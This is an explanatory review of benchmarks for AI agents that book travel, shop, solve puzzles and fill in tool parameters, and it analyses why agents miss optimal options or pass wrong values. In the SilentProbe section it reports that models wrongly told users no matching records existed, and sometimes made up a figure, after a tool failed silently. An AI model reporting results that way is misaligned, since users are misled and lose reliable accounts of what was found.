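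Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, write this kind of task as a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise *f*(*x*) over all *x* in *X*, subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*) = *c*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ *d*ⱼ

Here *X* contains every option or combination of options, and *f* is the objective, such as the total price. The equations express exact requirements, such as the name of the destination, and the inequalities express limits, such as a review score of at least 8. To maximise a rating, the agent minimises its negative. An option *b* in the feasible set *F* is optimal if

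*f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *F*

The constraints mention only *x* itself, but this last condition covers the whole feasible set.

### Why choosing piece by piece fails

Suppose a user wants the cheapest trip that combines one flight and one hotel night, starting on either Friday or Saturday. The flight and the hotel must be for the same day.

| Day | Hotel | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
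| Friday | €100 | €250 | €350 |
| Saturday | €130 | €180 | €310 |

An agent that picks the cheapest hotel first will choose the Friday hotel. It then has to take the €250 flight, and the user pays €40 more than necessary. This trip still meets every constraint, so the Friday hotel isn't a decoy, and checking the constraints would not reveal the mistake.

Choosing the cheapest flight first happens to give the right answer here, but if the Saturday hotel cost €190, the Saturday trip would cost €370 and Friday would be cheaper. The agent has to compare totals because the flight and hotel must be on the same day. If the days didn't have to match, it could choose each separately, taking the Saturday flight and the Friday hotel for €280.

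### The COMPASS benchmark

COMPASS has 281 tasks in which a user wants to visit a US national park. They have three levels:

| Level | What the agent recommends | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| I | a hotel | 142 |
| II | a hotel and flights | 69 |
| III | a hotel, flights and a park permit | 70 |

On level III, the permit may be available only on certain days, which then determine the dates of the flights and the hotel.

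In 154 tasks, the objective is a single quantity, most often the price. In the other 127, the user has several wishes, such as a gym, a spa and an airport shuttle, and wants the option that fulfils the most.

The database covers 20 parks in August 2025 and contains 50 permits, more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. Qin and colleagues collected the hotel data from Booking.com. A hotel offer is a particular room on particular dates, with its own price and cancellation policy, so one hotel can have many offers. The agent has 18 tools for searching this data, doing arithmetic, taking notes and checking that the offers it recommends exist.

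To find the true optimum, a program solves each task by exhaustive search:

1. It turns the hard constraints into database filters.
2. It expands flexible wishes into lists. "Any weekend in August", for example, becomes a list of specific dates.
3. It goes through all the combinations and discards those that break a constraint.
4. It calculates the objective for each remaining combination and finds the best one.

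One user wants the cheapest six nights near Death Valley for at most $1,400, and later adds that the hotel must have air conditioning and be within 40 km of the park. The program finds 51 feasible offers, and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. A trip to Arches National Park with flights and a guided tour has 19,589 feasible combinations.

The feasibility rate is the percentage of tasks in which the agent's final recommendation meets all the constraints. The optimality rate is the percentage in which it is also among the best 5% or 10% of the feasible set. A recommendation can therefore count as optimal without being the best one. The best 5% contains two offers in the Death Valley task but almost a thousand combinations in the Arches task.

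### The gap between feasible and optimal

The models recommended feasible options in 70–90% of the tasks but reached only 20–60% optimality. The users stated their objective, for example by asking for the cheapest option, so the models didn't have to guess it.

These rates are still far above chance, since an agent picking at random from the feasible options would choose one in the top tenth 10% of the time.

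The models failed for different reasons. On level II, open Qwen3 models often found no feasible trip. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually still found one, but it was less often good.

Some simulated users asked the agent to double-check its recommendation, but this didn't significantly change the optimality rate of any of the seven models compared. GPT-5 recommended a top-5% option to 52.4% of these users and 55.6% of those who trusted its recommendation. An agent can recheck the price and amenities of its chosen hotel without learning anything about the hotels it never looked at.

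The design of the conversations probably widens the gap. Half of the simulated users point out broken constraints, so the agent can correct them. But the simulated users are instructed not to comment on how well a recommendation meets the objective. A real traveller often couldn't do so either, because they don't know whether a cheaper trip exists. Still, the two rates partly reflect how much feedback the agent received, as well as how hard filtering and optimising are.

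### Checks on the simulated users

GPT-5 plays the users. Its instructions change at each turn to control when it reveals the next constraint and whether it complains about a broken one. The 108 types of user differ in how quickly they reveal constraints, how closely they check the agent's suggestions, whether they question its advice, and which of nine conversational styles they use. In one style the user is extremely polite, and in another the user soon starts swearing.

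Independent annotators checked 198 replies from 45 conversations. They gave them an average of 3.9 out of 5 for clarity and 3.7 for how well they fitted the conversation. They also found these errors:

| Error by the simulated user | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Invented a requirement or preference | 6.1% |
| Failed to reveal a constraint when instructed | 4.0% |
| Wrongly objected to a recommendation | 0.5% |

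Qin and colleagues call the error rates very low, citing the last two figures. The invented requirements matter more, because they occurred in about 12 replies and so could have affected as many as 12 of the 45 conversations. If a simulated user invents a need for a gym, a good agent will look for a hotel with one. The scoring program doesn't account for the gym, so it may mark the agent down for missing a cheaper hotel.

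Over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended a top-5% option in 31.9% to 35.0% of the tasks, so random variation has little effect on the total. The simulator's errors could still bias the total, because they would be present in every run.

### How much an agent has to look at

If an agent examines *k* feasible options at random, its chance of seeing at least one from the best 5% is about

1 − 0.95^*k*

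An agent that examines options at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one from the top 5% after 10 options, 64% after 20 and 90% after 45. Finding the single best option is much harder. One sample task has 1,800 feasible trips, and an agent that examined 45 of them at random would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing the best one.

Real searches aren't random. A search returns many offers for the same dates, and an agent learns little about prices on the following Tuesday from 45 offers for an expensive weekend. An agent can also do better than chance by searching where low prices are likely.

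Qin and colleagues tested this with a request for the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August. GPT-5 looked up which dates fell midweek, when it expected lower prices, and sampled departures from early, middle and late August. Claude Sonnet 4 tried only two of the 27 possible start dates, 5 and 12 August, and booked a hotel for dates that didn't match the flights. Midweek prices in this database were lower on average, as GPT-5 guessed, but the cheapest trip could still start on another day.

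Across the whole benchmark, stronger models made more distinct tool calls and retrieved more distinct offers. Qin and colleagues conclude that insufficient exploration is the main reason for the gap. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a stronger model may also be better at comparing the offers it finds.

Failed tool calls are a poor explanation for the gap. The paper states that frontier models have an error rate below 1%, but its own table shows this only for the Claude models:

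| Model | Calls with an error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51% |
| GPT-5 | 1.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.03% |

Even 1.45% is far too low to account for GPT-5's failures. But the table counts only calls to nonexistent tools, invalid parameters and values that made a tool fail, so a valid search for the wrong week doesn't count as an error.

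### What sorting changes

When a hotel search can filter by every constraint and sort by price, as in the Lisbon task, the agent can find the best option with a single call instead of comparing 45 options itself.

The search tools in COMPASS can't sort, but they accept a maximum price. An agent that has found a room for €120 can search again with a limit of €119 to check for a cheaper one. If the tool searches all the offers and returns nothing, €120 is the lowest price in whole euros, and the agent doesn't need to see the other offers.

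Sorting helps less when the total depends on several choices. For the Yellowstone trip, the agent could run a sorted hotel search and a sorted flight search for each of the 27 start dates, assuming that only one airport is suitable. It would then add up each pair and choose the lowest total:

lowest total = min over dates *d* of (cheapest hotel on *d* + cheapest flight on *d*)

That takes 54 searches, which is manageable for a program but slow for an agent making one call at a time. Sorting by price also doesn't help a user who wants the hotel that fulfils the most wishes. Because the results depend so heavily on the search tool, a low optimality rate in COMPASS doesn't show how well an agent would do on a booking site that sorts its results.

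### Enough information but the wrong choice

More exploration helps only if the agent can use what it finds. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) tested this on newer models with 120 optimisation problems, each presented through two sets of tools. The problems include assigning jobs to vehicles, choosing a route and arranging machines. Two separately written programs confirmed that each problem has exactly one best solution.

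Each lookup uses part of the agent's budget, which is too small to look up everything but large enough to find all the facts it needs. The agent can submit only one solution. A program then checks whether the solution is feasible and optimal, and whether the agent had gathered enough information to work out the best one.

| Model | Feasible | Enough information | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 81.5% | 38.6% |
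| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 89.9% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1% | 86.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.8% | 79.7% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.9% | 37.9% | 5.4% |

Even when GPT-5.6 Sol had enough information, it missed the best solution 58% of the time. In one case, it had to choose a route with the lowest combined cost of travel time and transfers. Like the agent that booked the €100 hotel, it did well on one part of the total at the expense of the rest, choosing a route that was faster than the best one but had much higher transfer costs. Its combined cost was 63.3% higher than the best route's.

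Lack of exploration, the explanation Qin and colleagues give, may be the main problem when an agent faces thousands of travel offers, but these results show that it can't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in AlgoWorlds. The two benchmarks' optimality rates aren't comparable because AlgoWorlds accepts only the exact optimum.

Performance also depended strongly on the type of problem. Four of the seven models solved every task in which they had to choose the cheapest set of tickets that covered each required item exactly once. No model solved more than 1.4% of the route tasks. Xu and colleagues note that their exact algorithm for the ticket tasks has worse theoretical complexity than the one for the route tasks, so a problem's difficulty for a conventional program doesn't necessarily predict its difficulty for a language model.

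### Six purchases in a row

MemoryArena, a benchmark for agents that need to remember earlier work, includes 150 shopping tasks (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*). In each task, the agent buys six products in order, choosing each from five options. Typically, three of the five are compatible with the earlier purchases. The agent has to buy the compatible option with the highest rating, the highest price or the lowest price, depending on the instructions, and keep the whole set within a budget.

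In one task, the agent first buys a facial cleanser and then a toner. A gel cleanser goes with an astringent toner but not with a milky one. After ruling out the unsuitable toners, the agent has to compare the ratings of the rest.

| Model, with its full history | Correct purchases | Complete sets correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 12% |
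| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% |

An agent that understood compatibility but ignored the preference would get about a third of the purchases right, so all these models must have compared options at least sometimes. If each purchase had a 79% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 24% of the sets would be completely correct, but the actual rate is about half that. Some steps may be much harder than others, and an agent can also fail by exceeding the total budget.

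In one task, agents had to buy the cheapest brightening gel cream. GPT-5 mini stopped too early and bought the first option for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went back, looked at the others and found a suitable cream for $13.45. The instructions told the agents to compare all the candidates, and there were only five, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the mistake.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either. He et al. gave agents the correct results of earlier purchases and a short summary of how to proceed, which raised the share of correct sets by only 1.6 percentage points, from 1%. But these agents already had their full history, so the experiment mainly shows that having the facts in a more convenient form wasn't enough.

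MemoryArena tests a simpler kind of optimisation than the example of the trip on Friday or Saturday. The instructions define the best product separately at each step, so an agent that chooses correctly each time never has to give up a good cleanser to afford a better toner.

### Letting the agent write a program

A program can compare many combinations more easily than a language model can. In COMPASS, some agents could write Python scripts that called the travel tools directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a top-10% option in 66% of tasks when it could write these scripts, up from 57% when it couldn't.

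Without code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct calls, and its results were worse when it did. With code, it often made more than 30 calls and still did well. The script can both collect more offers and compare them exactly, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

*Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should offer agents typed actions, which are functions with defined inputs and structured results, instead of making them click through pages. In its example, a user needs a bed frame, mattress, desk, chair, floor lamp, air purifier and carpet. The agent has to find three candidates for each item and choose the set with the highest total rating for at most $1,000, so spending more on one item leaves less for the others.

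There are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets. An agent that operated a browser picked products one by one until it had exceeded the budget, and then stopped with some categories still empty. An agent with typed actions wrote a program that went through all the sets and kept the best one it could afford. In outline, the program works like this:

```
for each set with one product per category:
    cost  = sum of the prices
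    score = sum of the ratings
    if cost <= 1000 and score > best score so far:
        keep this set
```

The example shows what a program can do, but it doesn't measure how much code helps. Jiang and colleagues selected it from more than a hundred tasks that their system completed, and they don't report a success rate for the browser agent. The two agents also differed in more than code, since one had both code and structured data and the other had neither.

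### MathConstraint

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 mathematical puzzles, with and without a Python tool. One type of puzzle asks for a way to place queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The model has to give a valid solution or correctly state that none exists. The tool included solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and models could use it for up to eight rounds.

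| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% |

The paper reports an average gain of 28 percentage points for six frontier models, but the average for all twelve models is about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, but it ran without extended reasoning, so it had more to gain from doing the work in Python. A model that always answered "no solution" would have scored 30.7%, well above Sonnet's score without the Python tool.

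Many solutions took several attempts. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds, scores fell by up to 37 points. A model given the shorter limit in advance might have planned better, so the drop under a real four-round limit could be smaller.

These puzzles have constraints but no objective, because any valid solution counts. They are still relevant to optimisation, because proving that €310 is the lowest price means proving that no cheaper trip exists, which has the same form as proving that a puzzle has no solution. A solver can prove this by ruling out every possibility. But the benchmark doesn't require a proof, so a model can also get credit for guessing that no solution exists.

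### Does code remove the reasoning?

A program can take over the comparison, but the agent still has to decide what to compare. In the trip from Friday to Saturday, it could write any of these three programs:

| What the program minimises | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel price | Same day for both | Friday, €350 in total |
| Hotel price plus flight price | None | Friday hotel with Saturday flight, €280, but unusable |
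| Hotel price plus flight price | Same day for both | Saturday, €310 |

All three run without an error and find the exact minimum of what the agent wrote down, but only the last one solves the user's problem. The agent no longer has to add up prices itself, but it still has to recognise that the flight belongs in the total and that the dates must match.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows how this can go wrong. A user wanted hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to several museums. For each hotel *h*, the agent had to calculate

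total(*h*) = distance(*h*, museum 1) + distance(*h*, museum 2) + …

The browser agent instead planned one route through all the museums and used its length. The result looked plausible but answered a different question. Using a program to calculate the length would not necessarily have prevented this mistake, because the agent could have given it the same route.

Even the furniture program may contain this kind of mistake. The published version stores the total price and the total rating as whole numbers. If its helper functions drop the decimals, sets with ratings of 31.2 and 31.9 are treated as equal, and a set costing $1,000.80 passes the budget check. The program would be correct if it stored prices and the budget in cents, and ratings in tenths of a star.

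Experts also sometimes design a stand-in objective, which is easier to optimise and guides part of the search towards a good overall result. *OR-License* (2026), which tests agents on practical planning problems from operations research, reports that expert solutions used one in 38.7% of tasks, compared with 26.4% for agents. Agents built solutions greedily or by fixed rules in 29.6% of cases, compared with 19.4% for experts. Greedy steps can be reasonable, though, since some agents created candidates this way and then used a solver to choose among them.

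With code, much of the agent's reasoning therefore goes into choosing the data, constraints and objective. How much reasoning this takes depends on the task. In the furniture example, the user states the objective and the budget, so the agent has little to work out before the search, which was most of the work. In COMPASS, the agent has to gather the constraints over several turns and learn what each tool returns before it can write a useful script. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 still missed the top tenth in 34% of the tasks with code.

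AlgoWorlds would be a good benchmark for separating calculation from working out how the costs combine, because its agents had no code tool and usually gathered enough information. If a Python tool raised GPT-5.6 Sol's optimality rate close to 90%, most of its failures would have been calculation errors. If the rate hardly changed, the model probably hadn't worked out how the costs combine. A benchmark could also rerun an agent's program with different prices. A program that minimises only the hotel price can find the best trip by luck with one set of prices, but it will fail with others.

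## Parameter values taken from tool results and documentation

Once an agent has found the cheapest suitable hotel, it still has to fill in the booking call, and the tool may require an ID or a room code that the user has never seen. The value of an inferred parameter like this, which the user never states, can come from several sources, or the agent may have no source at all:

| Source | Example from a hotel booking |
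|---|---|
| An earlier tool result | The hotel's ID, from a search |
| The tool's documentation | The code for a double room, from the parameter's description |
| A default | One adult, if the tool assumes one and the user is travelling alone |
| General knowledge | The country code for Portugal |
| The conversation | The dates of a flight discussed earlier |
| The user's records | The home address in a saved profile |
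| Nowhere | A passport number that the agent can't look up or work out |

An agent can use the first four sources without knowing anything about this particular user.

The agent can simply copy some of these values, such as the ID of the only hotel in a search result. It has to reason when several values fit, when the value needs converting, or when it must first work out which tool would return the value.

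Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied the trajectories of ToolLLaMA, an early open model for tool use, and found five ways in which an agent can fill in parameters wrongly:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out a value that the task needs |
| Redundant information | Adds a restriction that the user never mentioned |
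| Hallucinated name | Uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have |
| Task deviation | Uses a value that doesn't match the task |
| Specification mismatch | Uses the wrong type, range or format |

In one example, a user asks about Australia, and the tool's `region` parameter takes an abbreviation. If the agent writes "Australia", the call fails because the format is wrong. But "US" is a correctly formatted value for the wrong country, so the tool runs normally and returns information about the United States.

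### From "with a pool" to a code

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find parameter values in the results of real travel tools. It uses 43 Booking.com functions for hotels, flights, car hire, attractions and taxis.

Suppose a user wants a few hotels with a pool and free wifi. The hotel search has a `filter` parameter, but it takes codes instead of words. The agent needs three steps to fill it in:

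1. It reads the parameter's description and learns that the codes come from another function, `Get_Filter`.
2. It calls `Get_Filter` and finds `facility::433` for a pool and `facility::107` for free wifi.
3. It calls the hotel search with `filter="facility::433, facility::107"`.

The agent therefore needs two of the sources in the table. The documentation shows where to find the code, and a tool result contains it. An agent that skipped the tool call might write "pool" in the filter, which is valid text but not a code the search recognises.

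Other values require some calculation. One user wants a taxi from the airport an hour after the plane lands, so the agent has to get the arrival time from the flight search and add an hour. It also has to wait for the flight search before looking up the pick-up point, because Melbourne has more than one airport.

### How annotators built the tasks

Zhong and colleagues created the 1,000 tasks in three stages:

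1. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 requests and tried to solve them by calling the functions. Its solutions contained many errors in the values and the order of the calls.
2. Senior annotators chose 100 of these tasks as templates. They clarified the requests, corrected the values and recorded the shortest sequence of calls that solved each task.
3. GPT-4o wrote nine variants of each template with different places, dates or numbers of people. Junior annotators filled in the new values.

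A task needs 5.07 tool calls on average. The agent can make some of them at the same time, so the shortest solution averages 3.26 steps. Of the tasks, 600 cover one domain and 400 combine several.

The 1,000 tasks are less varied than one might expect from so many, because all ten versions of a template require the same sequence of functions. The instructions for writing variants also prohibited changing the hotel filters, so if a template requires a pool, its nine variants do too.

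Annotators also deleted tool results that left a choice open. In the published example, the user wants to fly from Sydney to Melbourne. The search for Sydney returned the Australian airport and one in Nova Scotia, Canada. The search for Melbourne returned five places, one of them an airport in Florida. Annotators kept one result for each city. This gives the task a single correct sequence of calls, which makes it easier to score but removes part of the real difficulty. Given the full results, GPT-4o had also searched for flights from Nova Scotia. An agent taking the finished test can't make this mistake, because it sees only one Sydney and can copy the ID.

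In the same example, the user wants a hotel for one night from 15 December, but the reference call wrongly gives a check-out date of 20 December, apparently left over from GPT-4o's original request for a longer trip. An agent that correctly worked out 16 December would not match the reference.

### Scores on ComplexFuncBench

In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 61.0% of the tasks and GPT-4o completed 60.5%. Qwen2.5-72B was the best open model at 40.1%, and Llama 3.1 405B completed 4.0%.

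GPT-4o got 80.55% of the individual calls right. If errors were independent, its success rate on a task with an average number of calls would be

0.8055^5.07 ≈ 33%

Its actual success rate was almost twice as high. Differences between the domains explain only a small part of the gap:

| Domain | Calls per task | Correct calls | Success if errors were independent | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
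| Hotels | 4.29 | 82.0% | 43% | 70.0% |
| Flights | 5.33 | 85.5% | 43% | 65.3% |
| Car hire | 4.57 | 86.9% | 53% | 72.0% |
| Attractions | 3.60 | 87.6% | 62% | 82.0% |
| Several domains | 6.00 | 75.1% | 18% | 42.8% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the predictions in the table average 37%, still far below GPT-4o's actual success rate of 60.5%, so its errors must cluster within tasks. If a task succeeds only when all its calls are right, all of GPT-4o's wrong or missing calls are in the 39.5% of tasks it failed, so roughly half the calls in those tasks were wrong or missing.

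The scoring helps produce these clusters. When a call doesn't match the reference, ComplexEval, the scoring program, returns an error message instead of the real result. Unless the agent corrects the call, it can't get the values that later calls need. One wrong filter code can therefore cause several calls to fail, so call accuracy understates how well a model fills in parameters when it has the right inputs.

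Wrong values were a large share of the errors for all four models that Zhong and colleagues analysed, reaching 78.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Stopping too early, before making all the necessary calls, accounted for 21.0% of GPT-4o's errors and 19.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These types of parameter caused particular trouble:

| Parameter | What it contains | Models that had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| `filter` | Codes for features such as a pool | GLM-4-Long, wrong more than 40% of the time |
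| `legs` | A list of flights with airport codes and dates | Qwen2.5-72B, wrong 38.1% of the time |
| `token` | A long string that identifies an offer, such as a flight | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| `slug` | A text ID for an attraction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

All of these values depend at least partly on earlier results, but a wrong value can have different causes. Zhong and colleagues attribute Claude's wrong tokens to failing to understand the user's constraints. In that case, Claude chose the wrong offer and then copied its token, so the mistake was in filtering the candidates. Some values are almost 600 characters long, so a model that chose correctly could still miscopy the value.

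Newer models have done much better, though the improvement has been uneven. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed scores of 65.5% for GPT-4.1 and 66.5% for a newer version of GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored lower, at 47.6% and 17.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but o1 had the highest score of the eight models on τ-bench's retail tasks, so it wasn't generally bad at calling tools.

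Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports 90.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model from March 2026, up from 71.5% for its predecessor. Google converted the requests to speech and used the published scoring program. A score above 90% leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish between the best models.

### Values found only in the documentation

When the right value depends on the documentation, a schema can list the allowed values so that a program can reject any others. Many tools describe the values only in prose, or not at all. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions in *SilentProbe*. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and only 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check. Most of the others may not need one, since a parameter for a person's name, for example, can't have a fixed list. But 40.1%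 of the API descriptions contained at least one constraint stated only in prose.

A commercial tool for finding people at companies shows what can go wrong. For seniority, it accepts `vp` but not `vice_president`. It also expects a range of company sizes in the form `51,200`, with a comma:

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
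| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

None of these calls produced an error. If the agent uses the wrong word for seniority, it may conclude that no vice presidents work at companies of that size. If it writes the range with a hyphen, the tool ignores the size limit and returns the same number of people as it would without one.

Li and colleagues sent 219 altered calls to live services from 27 companies. All 111 calls that violated a machine-checkable constraint in the schema produced an error. Of the 61 calls that violated a constraint stated only in prose, 44 failed silently. Several of the researchers work at Monid, whose service relayed the calls.

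Twelve models then attempted ordinary tasks that required such values. They used the values correctly 88–91% of the time when the description listed all the allowed ones in prose, but got the value wrong in all 88 attempts when it gave only examples. With the full list added to the schema, this failure occurred in none of 89 attempts.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose parameters with incomplete documentation and used tasks that avoided the provider's own terms, so a model could only guess the right value. The description suggested that the documentation contained this value, but the value was effectively unavailable. The 88 failures therefore don't show that the models reasoned badly. The models' handling of these failures is a more serious problem. They noticed the silent failure in only 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41%, they wrongly told the user that no matching records existed,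 and in another 12% they made up a figure.

A single sentence of documentation can matter a great deal. The documentation for τ-bench's order-lookup tool includes a warning that order IDs begin with "#". In *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) deleted this warning and its example and changed nothing else. With each wrong answer counted as 25 calls, the call count rose from the ideal level to 17.4 times that level. If the ideal solution takes one call, this corresponds to wrong answers in about two-thirds of the tasks.

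Huang's own benchmark has 344 tasks for 20 tools. Each tool has two descriptions, one that states a rule and one that omits it. If an agent succeeds only with the complete description, the missing rule probably caused its failures with the incomplete one. With the incomplete descriptions, 54% of wrong answers came without a rejected call, a refusal or a retry.

Documentation can also make a benchmark task impossible. Huang found that BFCL's reference call for adding a database server includes a nickname, but the tool's schema has no parameter for one. Seven of the eight requests tested stated the nickname, but an agent that followed the schema had nowhere to put it, and neither of the two models could produce the reference call.

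### Defaults and general knowledge

An agent that relies on a default value has to check that it suits the request. If a hotel search assumes one adult, the agent can leave out the number of guests for a user travelling alone, but doing so for a couple will return the wrong kind of room. The user may have mentioned only "my partner and I" without stating a number.

Some models make the opposite mistake and fill in parameters the task doesn't need. When Li and colleagues gave models a tool with twenty parameters, the calls had 5.4 parameters on average for a task that needed three. Some models invented a value for the pagination cursor, a code that marks where the next page of results begins, which an agent can't know before it has seen the first page. Two models filled in a parameter of this kind in every call, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every visible field, although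 the documentation doesn't mention this option.

A model can sometimes recall a value from general knowledge instead of looking it up, but the recalled value may be less precise. In ComplexFuncBench, the function that converts place names to coordinates returns a latitude of −37.81272 and a longitude of 144.98007 for Fitzroy Gardens in Melbourne. A model that remembered −37.81 and 144.98 would probably find much the same hotels within 10 km, but an exact comparison with the reference would mark its coordinates as wrong.

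### Nested values and conditional fields

In ParamBench, which Yu and colleagues published in August 2026, the model only has to fill in the parameters of the next call, as in their NESTFUL test. The 1,022 instances use 81 functions for managing cloud networks. Some instances come from the verified records of an agent that diagnoses network faults, and the researchers generated others, including the hard ones, from the schemas.

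Yu and colleagues distinguish three difficulties:

- Nesting means that a value contains other values. A filter for network routes, for example, is a list of objects, each of which contains another list.
- Conditional fields are parameters that become necessary, or take particular values, only if another parameter in the same call has a certain value.
- Derivation across calls means that the agent has to find a value in an earlier result, which may have dozens of fields in several layers.

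A tool for setting network routes has a conditional field. The parameter `NextHopType` determines what kind of device the traffic goes to next, and `NextHopId` identifies the device. The rule is:

`NextHopId` is necessary if `NextHopType` = "RouterInterface"

A conditional field changes what a single call should contain, unlike a conditional branch, which determines the call the agent makes. Schemas rarely express such rules in a form a program can check, so the agent has to read them in the descriptions.

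In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of the failed calls violated the schema. The rest followed the schema but had wrong values, which is strong evidence that enforcing the schema won't fix most of these errors. A call that follows the schema can still break a documented rule, for example by omitting `NextHopId` when only the description requires it.

The main test has 293 instances with 24 functions that the researchers kept out of their training data. Exact match counts a call as correct only if all its parameters equal the reference. The field score, F1, gives partial credit for individual fields. All figures are percentages:

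| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, three examples | Field score, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 41.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5 | 38.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 78.5 |

Stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.4 beat Qwen by about six instances. Most models got most fields right, which is why the field scores are high, but they often made at least one mistake in a call.

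Yu and colleagues also converted ComplexFuncBench to this format, and the same four models got between 42.5% and 46.5% of its calls exactly right when given three examples. This doesn't contradict the 90.8% that Google reports, because the converted test requires an exact match and cuts each earlier result off after 280 characters. No model could copy a token of almost 600 characters from a result shortened this way. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained, scored 44.7%. Such similar scores from such different models suggest that missing information limited them all.

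### Testing the difficulty rule

ParamBench sorts its instances into five levels with a fixed rule based on four numbers:

- *d* is the nesting depth of the required parameters.
- *c* is the number of conditional fields.
- *t* is the number of values that come from earlier results.
- *e* is how deep those values are in the earlier results.

The rule assigns the first level whose condition holds:

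| Level | Condition | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* = 0, *c* = 0 and *t* = 0 | 102 |
| 2 | *d* ≤ 1, *c* = 0, *t* ≤ 1 and *e* = 0 | 198 |
| 3 | *d* ≤ 2 and *c* = 0 | 208 |
| 4 | *d* ≤ 3 and *c* ≥ 1 | 256 |
| 5 | Anything else | 258 |

One published instance is about a database with slow queries. The user wants its performance curves for 3 to 9 a.m. Beijing time "today": queries and transactions per second, the number of slow queries, and memory and processor use. The reference call has four parameters:

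| Parameter | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `DBInstanceId` | The database's ID | An earlier result |
| `Key` | `DB_QPSTPS, DB_SlowLogs, DB_MemCpuUsage` | The measures in the request, translated into the tool's names |
| `StartTime` | 19:00 UTC on 3 June 2026 | The request, the time difference and an earlier result |
| `EndTime` | 01:00 UTC on 4 June 2026 | The same sources |

Beijing is eight hours ahead of UTC, so 3 a.m. there is 7 p.m. UTC the previous day. The agent can work out the date from an earlier result that records when the alert occurred.

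The benchmark labels this instance level 5, but under the printed rule it should be level 3 or 4. The parameters aren't nested (*d* = 0) and two values come from earlier results (*t* = 2), which rules out levels 1 and 2. Level 5 requires nesting, so the instance is level 4 if it has a conditional field and level 3 otherwise. The label may come from the generation plan, which assigned each function a target level.

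A general weakness of the rule is that the number of derivations can't raise a call above level 3. A call could need twenty values from earlier results, each nested several layers deep, and still be level 3 if *d* ≤ 2 and *c* = 0. The rule also ignores whether the agent has to convert a time or translate a description into the tool's terms, which is much of the work in this example.

Adding a difficulty can lower the level. For example, an instance with *d* = 3 drops from level 5 to level 4 if it has one conditional field instead of none.

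The levels seem to track difficulty for at least one small model. After training on a limited set of correct answers, Qwen3-8B got 85% of the level 1 instances right and none of the level 5 instances. But level 1 has only 20 test instances, and Yu and colleagues don't break down the frontier models' scores by level.

As in NESTFUL, exact matching may also reject equivalent answers, such as the same three measures in a different order.

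### Predicting a wrong value before the model writes it

Since a schema check misses nearly all of these errors, Yu and colleagues looked for a signal inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that influences what it writes next. They took the hidden state *h* just before the model wrote a parameter value and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate the probability that the value would be correct:

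*r* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on values that the researchers had compared with the reference answers. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The most accurate probe used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

On ParamBench, the probe scored a correct value higher than an incorrect one 98.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.986), compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model assigned to its output had an AUC of 0.914.

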